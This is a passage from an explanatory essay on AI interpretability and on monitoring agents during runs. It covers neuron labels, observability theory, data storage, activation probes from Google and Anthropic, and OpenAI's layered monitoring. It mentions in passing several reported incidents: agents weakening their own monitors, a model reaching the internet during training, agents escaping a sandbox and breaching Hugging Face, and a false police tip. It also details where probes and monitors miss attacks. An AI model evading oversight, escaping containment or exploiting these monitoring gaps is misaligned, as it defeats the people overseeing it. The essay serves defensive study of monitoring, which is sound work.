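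He also came to think of a neuron less as a name for an object and more as a gate that affects what passes through the rest of the network. *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates this change with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. Italy makes or grows all of these, though the connection is easy to miss.

The figures in the essay come from several models, and Cammarata examined them in different ways:

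| Model | What he examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture | The last layer | 99–100% of neurons easy to interpret, against almost none in the original |
| GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model | A random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, a large open-weight language model | "Preliminary audits" of neuron poles | Roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |
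| Models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3 | A hand-picked slice, with no full audit yet | Similar results, with details promised in a companion paper |

The image result is probably the most persuasive, because the model's size and the training data stayed the same. Cammarata thinks the later layers of the original overflowed because of flaws in its design, and that poor tools made them look even worse.

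For the language model, the audit counted poles, though news reports often shorten the figure to 90% of neurons. A neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B can have a positive or a negative activation, and each of these is a pole. A neuron that responded to cats at one pole and tax law at the other could count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both.

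*I Can See Everything* points out that it is also misleading to say the share of readable neurons rose from 1.7% to 90%. The 1.7% comes from a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on, which used a different method on GPT-2 XL. The new figure for GPT-2 XL, about 70%, is a fairer comparison, although the standard for "readable" has changed too. With a random sample of 500, chance would move the result by only about four percentage points either way. The choice of standard affects the result much more, and HeadTopics notes that the Qwen figures also depend on the auditors' thresholds.

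IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but mainly objected that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he did not think the work changed the big picture much. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, however, thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history.

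Nanda is right to worry about loose definitions, because a clever person can find something in common between almost any six objects. A label is more convincing when it predicts responses to new inputs. The "V shape" neuron, as its label predicts, responds to the corner of a pool table but not to a snail's shell. Henry recalls a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different set of texts in 2021 and the pattern did not hold. In a strict audit, people or software would write the labels from one set of data and test them on another. Readers should be able to judge from the companion paper how closely Cammarata's audits followed that standard.

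Other work gives his view some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's own neurons can describe its computations about as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and the researchers could change the answer by changing those neurons. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the neurons affect the output.

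A network's design also seems to matter. *Mixture-of-experts* models divide their simple units into groups, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well a classifier could detect concepts from a few neurons, and found that neurons in these models were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models. The gap was wider in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Cammarata saw roughly similar results for both designs. The two findings don't fully agree, perhaps because they measure different things.

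Nanda also raised a problem that better labels would not solve. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do one thing on its own and something else, possibly dangerous, when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and far more groups of three. Most pairs surely do nothing special, but nobody can tell from the labels which ones do. Cammarata agrees that neurons need studying in their circuits, and he expects each explanation to make the neighbouring ones easier to find. He called it highly speculative to think that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

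### A complete printout

Suppose a developer records and prints every activation from a run. GPT-2 XL's neurons alone would produce 307,200 numbers for a single token. A person who read one number per second, eight hours a day, every day, would need about eleven days to read them all. At that pace, reading the numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens would take 29 years.

No one could read through a long run of the 70-billion-weight model. Its running vectors over 100,000 tokens contain 66 billion numbers, which would make a stack of paper more than six kilometres high if printed double-sided at 500 numbers to a page.

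The printout shows every number in the model, but it would be odd to call the model a white box to someone reading the printout. It isn't a white box in Pope and Belrose's sense either, since they had in mind internals that a developer can change as well as read, and a developer can't train a printout.

The model's 66 billion numbers are hard to inspect partly because there are so many, but also because they have no labels. A thermostat that logged the temperature and the position of its switch every second for a century would also produce more than anyone could read in a lifetime. But a technician knows what every line means and what the thermostat ought to do, so she could have a computer search for moments when the heater was on above 20 °C and find the fault by reading only a few lines. A computer could search the model's numbers too, but without labels she wouldn't know what to search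 for.

Labels of the kind Cammarata describes would help a good deal. If the printout came from the agent that averaged eleven readings in Celsius with one in Fahrenheit, an auditor could search the pages near the calculation for neurons with labels about temperature scales. Some of the relevant neurons might have no label, since even if 70% of neurons have a single main meaning, as in GPT-2 XL, about 92,000 of that model's neurons would still lack one. An active "Fahrenheit" neuron would be a sign that the odd reading had registered somewhere in the network.

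To learn whether that neuron influenced the average, she would have to go back to the weights and rerun the step with the neuron switched off.

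## What inspection at runtime requires

Rerunning a step with one neuron switched off can help explain why an agent wrongly reported a mean temperature of 24 °C, but only after the report has gone out. To catch the mistake earlier, someone has to inspect the network's internals while the agent is still working.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguished three things a person can know about a computer program:

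- which algorithm it carries out (functional transparency)
- how the code carries it out (structural transparency)
- what happened when it ran on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware (run transparency)

Suppose an ordinary program averages the readings from the twelve office sensors. The algorithm is to add up the readings and divide by twelve, and a programmer can check that the code does this. But to find out that on one Tuesday the seventh sensor sent 68 while the other eleven sent 20, she would have to look at that day's run, because neither the algorithm nor the code contains the readings.

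Hardware can also fail in a single run. Creel gives the example of telescopes on high-altitude balloons that measure radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays flip bits in the telescopes' electronics, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The algorithm and code may be correct, so finding the fault requires knowledge of the hardware and the data it held during that run.

Creel argued that a person can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. For example, tracing every neuron's response to an input doesn't reveal what procedure a neural network has learned.

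She also argued that transparency does not have to be in real time. Even a simple calculation runs too fast for a person to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. That is enough to explain a result or repair a program, but not to prevent an irreversible action. At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second and the sorting procedure keeps only 100. If it discards the wrong ones, a programmer might learn why from a log but could not recover the discarded collisions.

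Runtime inspection requires reading and interpreting a system's internal state during a run, early enough to act on the findings. Run transparency alone is therefore not enough.

### When measurements reveal the internal state

Control engineers have an exact test for whether outside measurements are enough to work out what is going on inside a system. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea, which he called observability, around 1960. In the simplest case, the system changes in steps:

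$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

Here *x* is the internal state, a list of *n* numbers, and *y* contains the instrument readings. *A* and *C* are matrices, or grids of numbers. *A* turns the current state into the next one, and *C* turns the state into those readings. The engineer knows *A* and *C* and records *y*, but can't see *x*.

The first measurement is *Cx*(0), the second is *CAx*(0), and so on. Each one gives her another equation for the starting state, and she can stack them:

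$$\begin{bmatrix} y(0) \\ y(1) \\ \vdots \\ y(n-1) \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix} x(0)$$

She can recover the state if the matrix on the right has rank *n*, meaning that it has *n* rows none of which is a combination of the others. If the rank is less than *n*, measuring for longer would not help, because later measurements add no independent equations.

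For example, suppose a house has a living room and a garage, and *x* lists how many degrees each is above the outdoor temperature. With the heating off, the living room keeps 90% of its extra warmth each hour and the garage keeps 50%:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

If the only thermometer is in the living room, then *C* = [1 0] and the stacked matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

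The matrix has rank 1. Its column of zeros means the garage has no effect on any measurement. The record would look the same whether the garage started 4 or 40 degrees above the outdoor temperature.

Now suppose a display shows the sum of the two numbers, so that *C* = [1 1]. The stacked matrix becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0.9 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 2. If the display shows 14 now and 11 an hour later, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 14 and 0.9*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ = 11. The only solution is 10 degrees for the living room and 4 for the garage. The engineer can work out both values because the rooms cool at different rates.

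A system can pass the test and still give an inaccurate estimate. If the garage kept 89% of its warmth each hour, the rank would still be 2, but an error of 0.1 in the second measurement would change the estimate for the living room by 10 degrees. In the original house, the same error would change it by 0.25 degrees.

A thermometer in the living room can also be enough if the garage affects the living room. Suppose 5% of the garage's extra warmth reaches the living room each hour. The top right entry of *A* is then 0.05, and the rank is 2 even with *C* = [1 0]. The engineer can work out the garage's temperature from how slowly the living room cools. Similarly, a wrong number inside an agent may affect its text, though perhaps only weakly and many steps later.

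Kálmán's test is only an analogy for neural networks, because it assumes that the same *A* applies to every state. The unit from earlier, with weights of 3 and −1, outputs 0 for both (1, 5) and (1, 6), so nobody can use its output to tell those inputs apart. Its outputs for (2, 5) and (2, 5.5) do differ, so how much a measurement reveals depends on the input. Engineers have versions of the test for nonlinear systems, but these often apply only near a particular state.

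The analogy also doesn't cover what the state variables mean. The engineer knows from the start that *x*₁ is a temperature. Anyone with the weights and the exact tokens can compute every activation of a typical language model, so its state is fully observable in a loose sense, but we don't know what most of the activations represent. A customer without the weights is worse off than Kálmán's engineer, who at least knows the matrices *A* and *C*.

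### Monitorability, explainability and logging

Monitorability is a broader idea than inspecting internals. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British government, defines it as how well people can work out what a system is doing and whether it works as it should, from its behaviour and any other evidence they have. That evidence can include activations, but also records from outside the system, such as a bank statement.

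On the same day in December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) used a narrower definition, the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. This is easier to measure because a tester can plant faults and count how many a monitor catches. The accompanying report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

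Observability depends on the system and the sensors, and monitorability also depends on how good the monitor is. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI, found that a weak monitor oversees a strong agent better when it gets more computing time. But if a homeowner's only thermometer is in the living room, and the garage is not connected to that room, no amount of computing time would reveal the garage's temperature. The homeowner can still tell whether the living-room heating works, so a system can be monitorable for one purpose without being observable.

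Explainability is about whether someone can give an account of an output that a person can follow. The account may come weeks later, and a plausible one can be wrong. Logging only means keeping a record, which requires no understanding at all. The office agent's log could contain all twelve readings and the mean of 24 °C, and still nobody might notice the error. (Software engineers often use "observability" for the logs and measurements they collect from running services, which has little to do with Kálmán's test.)

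AISI also distinguishes between auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Runtime inspection is part of monitoring. Its readings could help an investigator later, but by then it would be too late to change what the agent did.

### Eight conditions

An operator who wants to inspect a system while it runs needs all of the following:

1. A point at which to take readings. In a language model, the residual stream after each layer will do, as long as the software copies it. Fast serving software often merges several calculations and never writes out the numbers in between, so an engineer may have to change it first. Without such a point, the operator has only inputs and outputs.

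2. A reading that arrives in time. An agent can send a payment in a second, while a break-in may take days. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI wants an AI reviewer to check its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces 90,000 tokens in that time. A late reading may help explain the damage but can't prevent it.

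3. A decoder that translates numbers into meaning. For a thermostat this is the circuit diagram, and for a network it might be a probe or a set of labelled neurons. An operator without a decoder might learn that one number in layer 40 is 0.31, but not whether that is good news.

4. Evidence that the decoder is right. A wrong label can be worse than none, because people act on it. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that their colleagues had not known about. An operator could similarly test a Fahrenheit detector on runs where she has planted a Fahrenheit reading and on runs where she has not. (Probes for some properties are much more accurate than others.)

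5. Coverage of the states that matter. A Fahrenheit detector won't notice that the agent has mixed up two dates, just as the living-room thermometer reveals nothing about an unconnected garage. OpenAI screens much of its agents' activity with activation probes, but NDTV Profit reports that its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding traffic skip them because the probes are so sensitive. Those runs go straight to the AI reviewer, which examines reasoning and tool use. This may well be a more thorough check, but it is not a reading of the model's activations.

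6. No disturbance of the run. Copying activations does not change the model's answer, although it takes time. Switching off a neuron does change the run, so an operator should try that on a copy. There is also a slower kind of disturbance. If developers train a model to produce reassuring readings, it may learn to produce them without behaving any better.

7. A record tied to that run. It should include the model version, the exact input, the settings and the time of each reading. Otherwise an operator may stop the right run but be unable to show afterwards that the alarm was justified. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends keeping records out of the agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitors. How long the operator keeps them also matters. It took 72 days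 for anyone to detect a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police, so a log that the company deleted after 30 days would have been no use.

8. Someone or something able to intervene. An alarm does little good if nobody can pause the agent or revoke its passwords. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model that had reached the live internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going.

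Human review is hard to scale. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that security analysts already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They also describe a bank whose agents vet new clients. When a monitor flags a decision, the reviewer needs to understand banking as well as alerts to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. Software can stop an agent faster than a person can, but it will also stop some agents that were doing nothing wrong.

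### A flight recorder, a debugger and a served model

An aircraft's flight recorder is popularly known as a black box, but its purpose is to make a flight easier to understand. It stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. Investigators know how to convert these into ordinary units, but they normally read them only after an accident. During the flight, the pilots use their instruments, which show some of the same information while they can still respond to it.

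Using a software debugger is much closer to runtime inspection. A programmer chooses a line of code, and the program stops when it gets there. She can then read the variables and change one before letting the program continue. The variable names help her understand the values, but they can mislead. In the office example, a variable called "mean_celsius" would hold an average that includes a Fahrenheit reading.

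Stopping a program can also hide the fault. Suppose two parts of a program each read a bank balance of 100, add 10 and save the result. If both read the balance before either one saves, the final balance is 110 instead of 120. If a programmer pauses one part before it reads the balance, the other has time to finish, so the balance comes out as 120 and the fault doesn't appear. It is also impractical for a bank to pause its payment system whenever a programmer wants to look at a variable.

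The third case is an open-weight model that a company runs on its own servers with standard software, which discards the activations.

| Condition | Flight recorder | Software debugger | Open-weight model, activations discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point to read | Yes, at the sensors | Yes, at almost any line of code | Available, but the company doesn't use it |
| A reading in time | No, investigators usually read it afterwards | Yes, the program waits | No |
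| A decoder | Yes, with known units | Mostly, through variable names | Perhaps for a few properties |
| Evidence that the decoder is right | Yes, from calibrated sensors | Partial, because names can mislead | Only if someone has tested it on this model |
| Coverage | Quantities chosen in advance | Whatever the programmer thinks to check | None |
| No disturbance | Yes | No, pausing changes the timing | Yes, since nobody takes a reading |
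| A record of the run | Yes | Only if the programmer saves one | Only if the company keeps the tokens, model version and settings |
| Ability to intervene | No | Yes | Yes, but without internal readings to prompt it |

The company has the weights, controls the software and can stop the agent at any time, so it could fix several of these problems with ordinary engineering. Finding a good decoder is harder, because even the model's developer may not have one.

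### How much data a run produces

Copying the residual stream takes a lot of storage. In the 70-billion-weight model, with 80 layers and a running vector of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, every token produces

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 megabytes. A million tokens come to about 1.3 terabytes. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second around the clock would fill 5.7 terabytes a day, and that doesn't count the documents it reads.

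These figures also leave out the neurons inside the layers. If each layer has 28,672 of them, a common size for models like this, they add another 4.6 megabytes per token, compared with the four bytes needed to store the token itself as a number.

An operator can save space by storing the vector from only one layer, which takes about 16 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes per million tokens. She can save much more by running ten probes as the model works, storing their scores and discarding the activations. At two bytes per score, a million tokens would need only 20 megabytes. But she can't later check for anything the probes didn't look for, such as whether the network registered a Fahrenheit reading.

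Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractical for the bank to keep even text logs of every reasoning step and tool call. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, and note that network engineers handle large volumes of traffic by logging perhaps one packet in 1,000.

Random sampling is more likely to catch problems that recur. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its probes for further review. If a problem appears in 20 separate pieces of that activity, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will be reviewed. If it appears only once, the chance is 5%.

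Reserving thorough checks for suspicious cases also reduces computing costs. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which screen a model's outputs, originally added 23% to the computing cost. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more thorough one on whatever the light check flagged.

### Storing the tokens and recomputing the rest

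Another way to save space is to store only the tokens and recompute the activations when somebody needs them. This works for most language models because they are transformers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model generates.

A million tokens take up about 4 megabytes, compared with 1.3 terabytes for the residual stream. Recomputing the residual stream is fairly quick because the software has the whole text and can process many tokens at once. A 70-billion-weight model needs about 140 billion operations per token, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second, hardware could process a million tokens in about two and a half minutes. Attention over long texts adds to that time, sometimes considerably.

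The investigator has to feed in the recorded tokens rather than let the model write the text again, because software picks tokens at random and a second attempt could differ after a few words. She also needs the exact tokens, since the same word can be one token or several, and a log that stores only readable text may not show which. If the agent compacted its history, she needs both the full text from before the summary and the shorter text the model received afterwards.

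Recomputation is impossible if the weights are gone or inaccessible. Henry notes, for example, that after the July attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

Different numerical settings can also change the result. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In a common 16-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers just above 2,048 is 2. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048 again, and so does adding another 1. But if the computer adds the two 1s together first, then adds their sum to 2,048, it gets 2,050. A server may group its calculations differently depending on how many other customers are using it.

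Most of these differences are tiny, though they can push a probe's score across a threshold. Larger differences can arise if the company served the model with weights rounded to four bits and the investigator reruns the 16-bit version. In a mixture-of-experts model, even a small difference may send a token to another expert, so different neurons handle it.

Recomputation can also hide a hardware fault. For example, a cosmic ray can strike the server's memory and flip one bit of an activation. In the same 16-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. When the investigator reruns the tokens on a healthy machine, she gets 0.5 and sees nothing wrong. The rerun shows her only what the hardware should have computed, so she would need a reading or an error report from the original run to discover the fault.

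A recorded run can also be used to test new monitors. OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring in place. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it chose the test, and a new kind of incident might be harder to spot.

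### Who can do this when the weights are closed

If a company keeps its weights secret, only the company and the people it gives access to can read or recompute the activations. A customer typically gets text and a record of tool calls, perhaps with some token probabilities. She may be able to stop an agent and revoke its passwords, but she has to rely on the company for any internal readings.

Outside evaluators need permission too. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with major developers. Earlier reports claimed that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. Even with full access to the weights before release, AISI would not see what the model does later when customers use it.

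Evaluators who work inside a company could watch live runs if they had permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants such evaluators to come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. He compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*.

Customers have some evidence that the developer doesn't control. The Mitiga executive points out that the vendor keeps the full record of a hosted agent's activity, but the customer keeps the logs of the systems the agent used. If an agent changes a password, the password system records it, whatever the agent wrote about the change.

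A developer could also give customers the readings without the weights, such as an estimate for every token of how likely the agent is to be confusing two temperature scales. Customers would then have to trust the developer's decoder or test it with their own examples. Otherwise, a customer who wants to read activations during a run needs to run an open-weight model on hardware she controls and find or train the decoder herself.

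## Detecting a property from activations with probes

An operator who runs an open-weight model still needs a decoder for its activations, and the simplest kind to build is a probe. She can train one on labelled examples of the property she wants to detect, without a theory of how the network works. With the office agent, she might want to detect whether the model's activations encode that one of the temperatures in its input is in Fahrenheit.

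### How to build a probe

The operator starts by collecting examples, perhaps 1,000 texts in which one reading is in Fahrenheit and 1,000 in which every reading is in Celsius. She labels the first group 1 and the second group 0. Then she runs the texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. This gives a vector *h* for each token, with 8,192 numbers in the 70-billion-weight model.

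A linear probe has one weight for each of those numbers, plus a constant *b*:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The dot product *w·h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ converts the score *z*, which can be any number, into a probability. For example, if there are two activations *h* = (2, 1) with weights *w* = (1.5, −0.5), and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82.

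To fit *w* and *b*, she needs a measure of how wrong the probe is, called a loss. The usual loss is −ln *p* if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is 0. When *p* is 0.82, the loss is about 0.2 if the text contains a Fahrenheit reading and about 1.7 if it doesn't. Training adjusts *w* and *b* in small steps to reduce the average loss, without changing the language model's weights.

The probe produces a score for every token, but the operator needs one decision for the whole text, so she has to combine the scores. She could take their mean, their maximum, or the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens. She could also keep a moving average, in which each new value is half the latest score and half the previous average, and use the highest value it reaches. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens and learns during training how to compute the weights from the activations.

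These rules can produce very different results. In the table below, ordinary tokens score −2, suspicious ones score 4, and the alarm threshold is 2. The attention probe gives a suspicious token 500 times the weight of an ordinary one.

| Rule | 1,000 tokens, ten suspicious in a row | 1,000 tokens, one stray suspicious token | 100,000 tokens, ten suspicious in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.94 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
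| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Moving average, highest value | 3.99 | 1 | 3.99 |
| Highest mean over ten tokens | 4 | −1.4 | 4 |
| Attention | 3.01 | 0.00 | −1.71 |

The mean never sets off the alarm. Attention works on the short texts, but in the long one the 99,990 ordinary tokens together outweigh the ten suspicious ones. The maximum sets off the alarm every time, but it also does so when a single ordinary token scores above the threshold by chance, and longer texts contain more of these tokens. If one ordinary token in 100,000 scores that high, the maximum gives a false alarm on about 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 100,000.

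The operator picks the threshold using examples held out of training. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real cases the probe flags, but also raises the share of harmless texts it flags. The operator can then run the probe live. The serving software scores each new token, updates the combined score, and alerts someone or pauses the agent if the combined score crosses the threshold.

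### What a probe costs to run

A probe on one layer of the 70-billion-weight model uses about 16,000 operations per token, while the model uses about 140 billion. The probe uses so few operations because the model has already computed the activations. A second language model that reads the same text has to process every token through its own layers.

Even a probe that reads every layer takes very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, so a probe that reads all of them takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model with four billion weights takes about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

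Anthropic's first safety classifiers were separate models that raised computing costs by about 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they also refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A language model has some advantages over a probe as a monitor. It can follow a written description of what to look for, without needing thousands of labelled examples, and it can give reasons for its verdict. It also works on text from a closed model.

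### Long prompts at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only the activations for the user's input, taken from one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because harmful requests resemble ordinary work. For example, a programmer asking where her own code is vulnerable may use much the same words as an attacker.

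Since attacks are rare, the researchers wanted very few false alarms on ordinary traffic. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack.

They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because the activations for a full set of prompts with up to a million tokens would not fit in their accelerators' memory. They then tested the probes on long prompts, made by placing a harmful request before, after or among several code repositories. For comparison, they built long harmless prompts in a similar way and asked ordinary language models to judge both kinds.

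| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.06% | 0.7% |

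The mean probe and the attention probe both missed most of the long attacks. A MultiMax probe computes several scores for each token and adds up the highest value of each across the text. The version in the table caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but at 22 times the training cost.

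The selected probe was much weaker against some other attacks. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 14% and 21% of them, respectively.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade accepts prompts whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above a higher one, and sends the rest to the language model. With about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, although they warn that the error bars are wide. Running the probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini.

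### Whole conversations at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own design the same month. Its probe is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses activations from all the layers to score both the prompt and the reply as the model generates it. Reading the reply in context matters because an attacker can ask the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, and the reply may then look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

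A probe that works during the reply is awkward to train because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations might start with the same harmless question about fertiliser, but only one later turns to explosives. With the usual training method, the opening is labelled 1 in one example and 0 in the other, so the probe learns to give it a probability of 50%, which is far too high for a harmless question.

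Cunningham and colleagues solved this by changing how much each token counts. They first average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single stray token has little effect. If the average at position *t* is *z̄ₜ*, the cost at that position gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s}}$$

For example, if a text had only two positions, with averages of −3 and 2, the first would get less than 1% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for scoring the opening of a conversation as harmless, even if the conversation later turns harmful. It heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, because that alarm gets a large weight. During live use, the software keeps a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

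The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to get past the safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

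In the full system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a Haiku classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange.

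People hired to attack the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This tested the system harder than a fixed set of examples would, because the attackers could try something new whenever an attempt failed.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

By Anthropic's figures, about 55,000 out of a million exchanges go to the second stage, and only 500 end in a refusal. Most exchanges that the probe flags are therefore not refused, which is normal when what it looks for is rare.

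If one in 10,000 items is a real case, a probe with 95% recall that scans a million items will flag 95 of the 100 real cases. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, it will raise 9,999 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 106 will be real. A company that shut down an agent at every alarm would nearly always be responding to a false one.

A second stage improves this a great deal. Suppose a reviewer, which could be a language model, confirms 90% of the real cases it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

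| | Real cases | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| The probe flags | 95 | 9,999 |
| The reviewer confirms | about 86 | about 100 |

Nearly half the remaining alarms are now genuine, and the expensive reviewer read only 1% of the traffic. But the two stages together miss 14 cases, while the probe alone would have missed five.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the probe's. If both mistake chemistry homework for a weapons request, the reviewer will confirm many more than 100 harmless items. For this reason, a language model can work better when paired with a probe than with another language model. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attack attempts, scores from the probe and an external classifier agreed less closely than scores from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also worked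 better than combining the two classifiers.

A second stage can't recover a case that the probe never flagged, which is the reason to also send the reviewer a random sample of the unflagged items. In the example, a 5% sample is about 49,500 items, nearly five times as many as the probe flagged. The probe missed five real cases, so the sample would contain 0.25 of a real case on average. The reviewer would also wrongly confirm about 495 harmless items, which makes sampling a very inefficient way to catch known problems.

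Reviewing the sample makes more sense as a check on the probe. Suppose agents start misbehaving in a new way 200 times per million items, and the probe detects none of it. The sample would contain about ten of these cases, and the reviewer would find about nine. The operator would learn that the probe misses this kind of misbehavior and could estimate how many cases it misses.

### OpenAI's layers

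OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring, beginning with activation probes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

The next layer is the AI reviewer, a language model. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. The agent can read the full history, including text from before a compaction, and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that may need a quick response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying even if nobody is in danger. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can pause the work automatically.

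Frontier training runs and internal coding traffic do not go through the probes, perhaps because such sensitive probes would flag too much of this traffic to save much work. If a probe flags 80% of the items, reviewing everything means reviewing only a quarter more items. For these runs, the language model checks the agent at the end of every turn and whenever the agent compacts its history.

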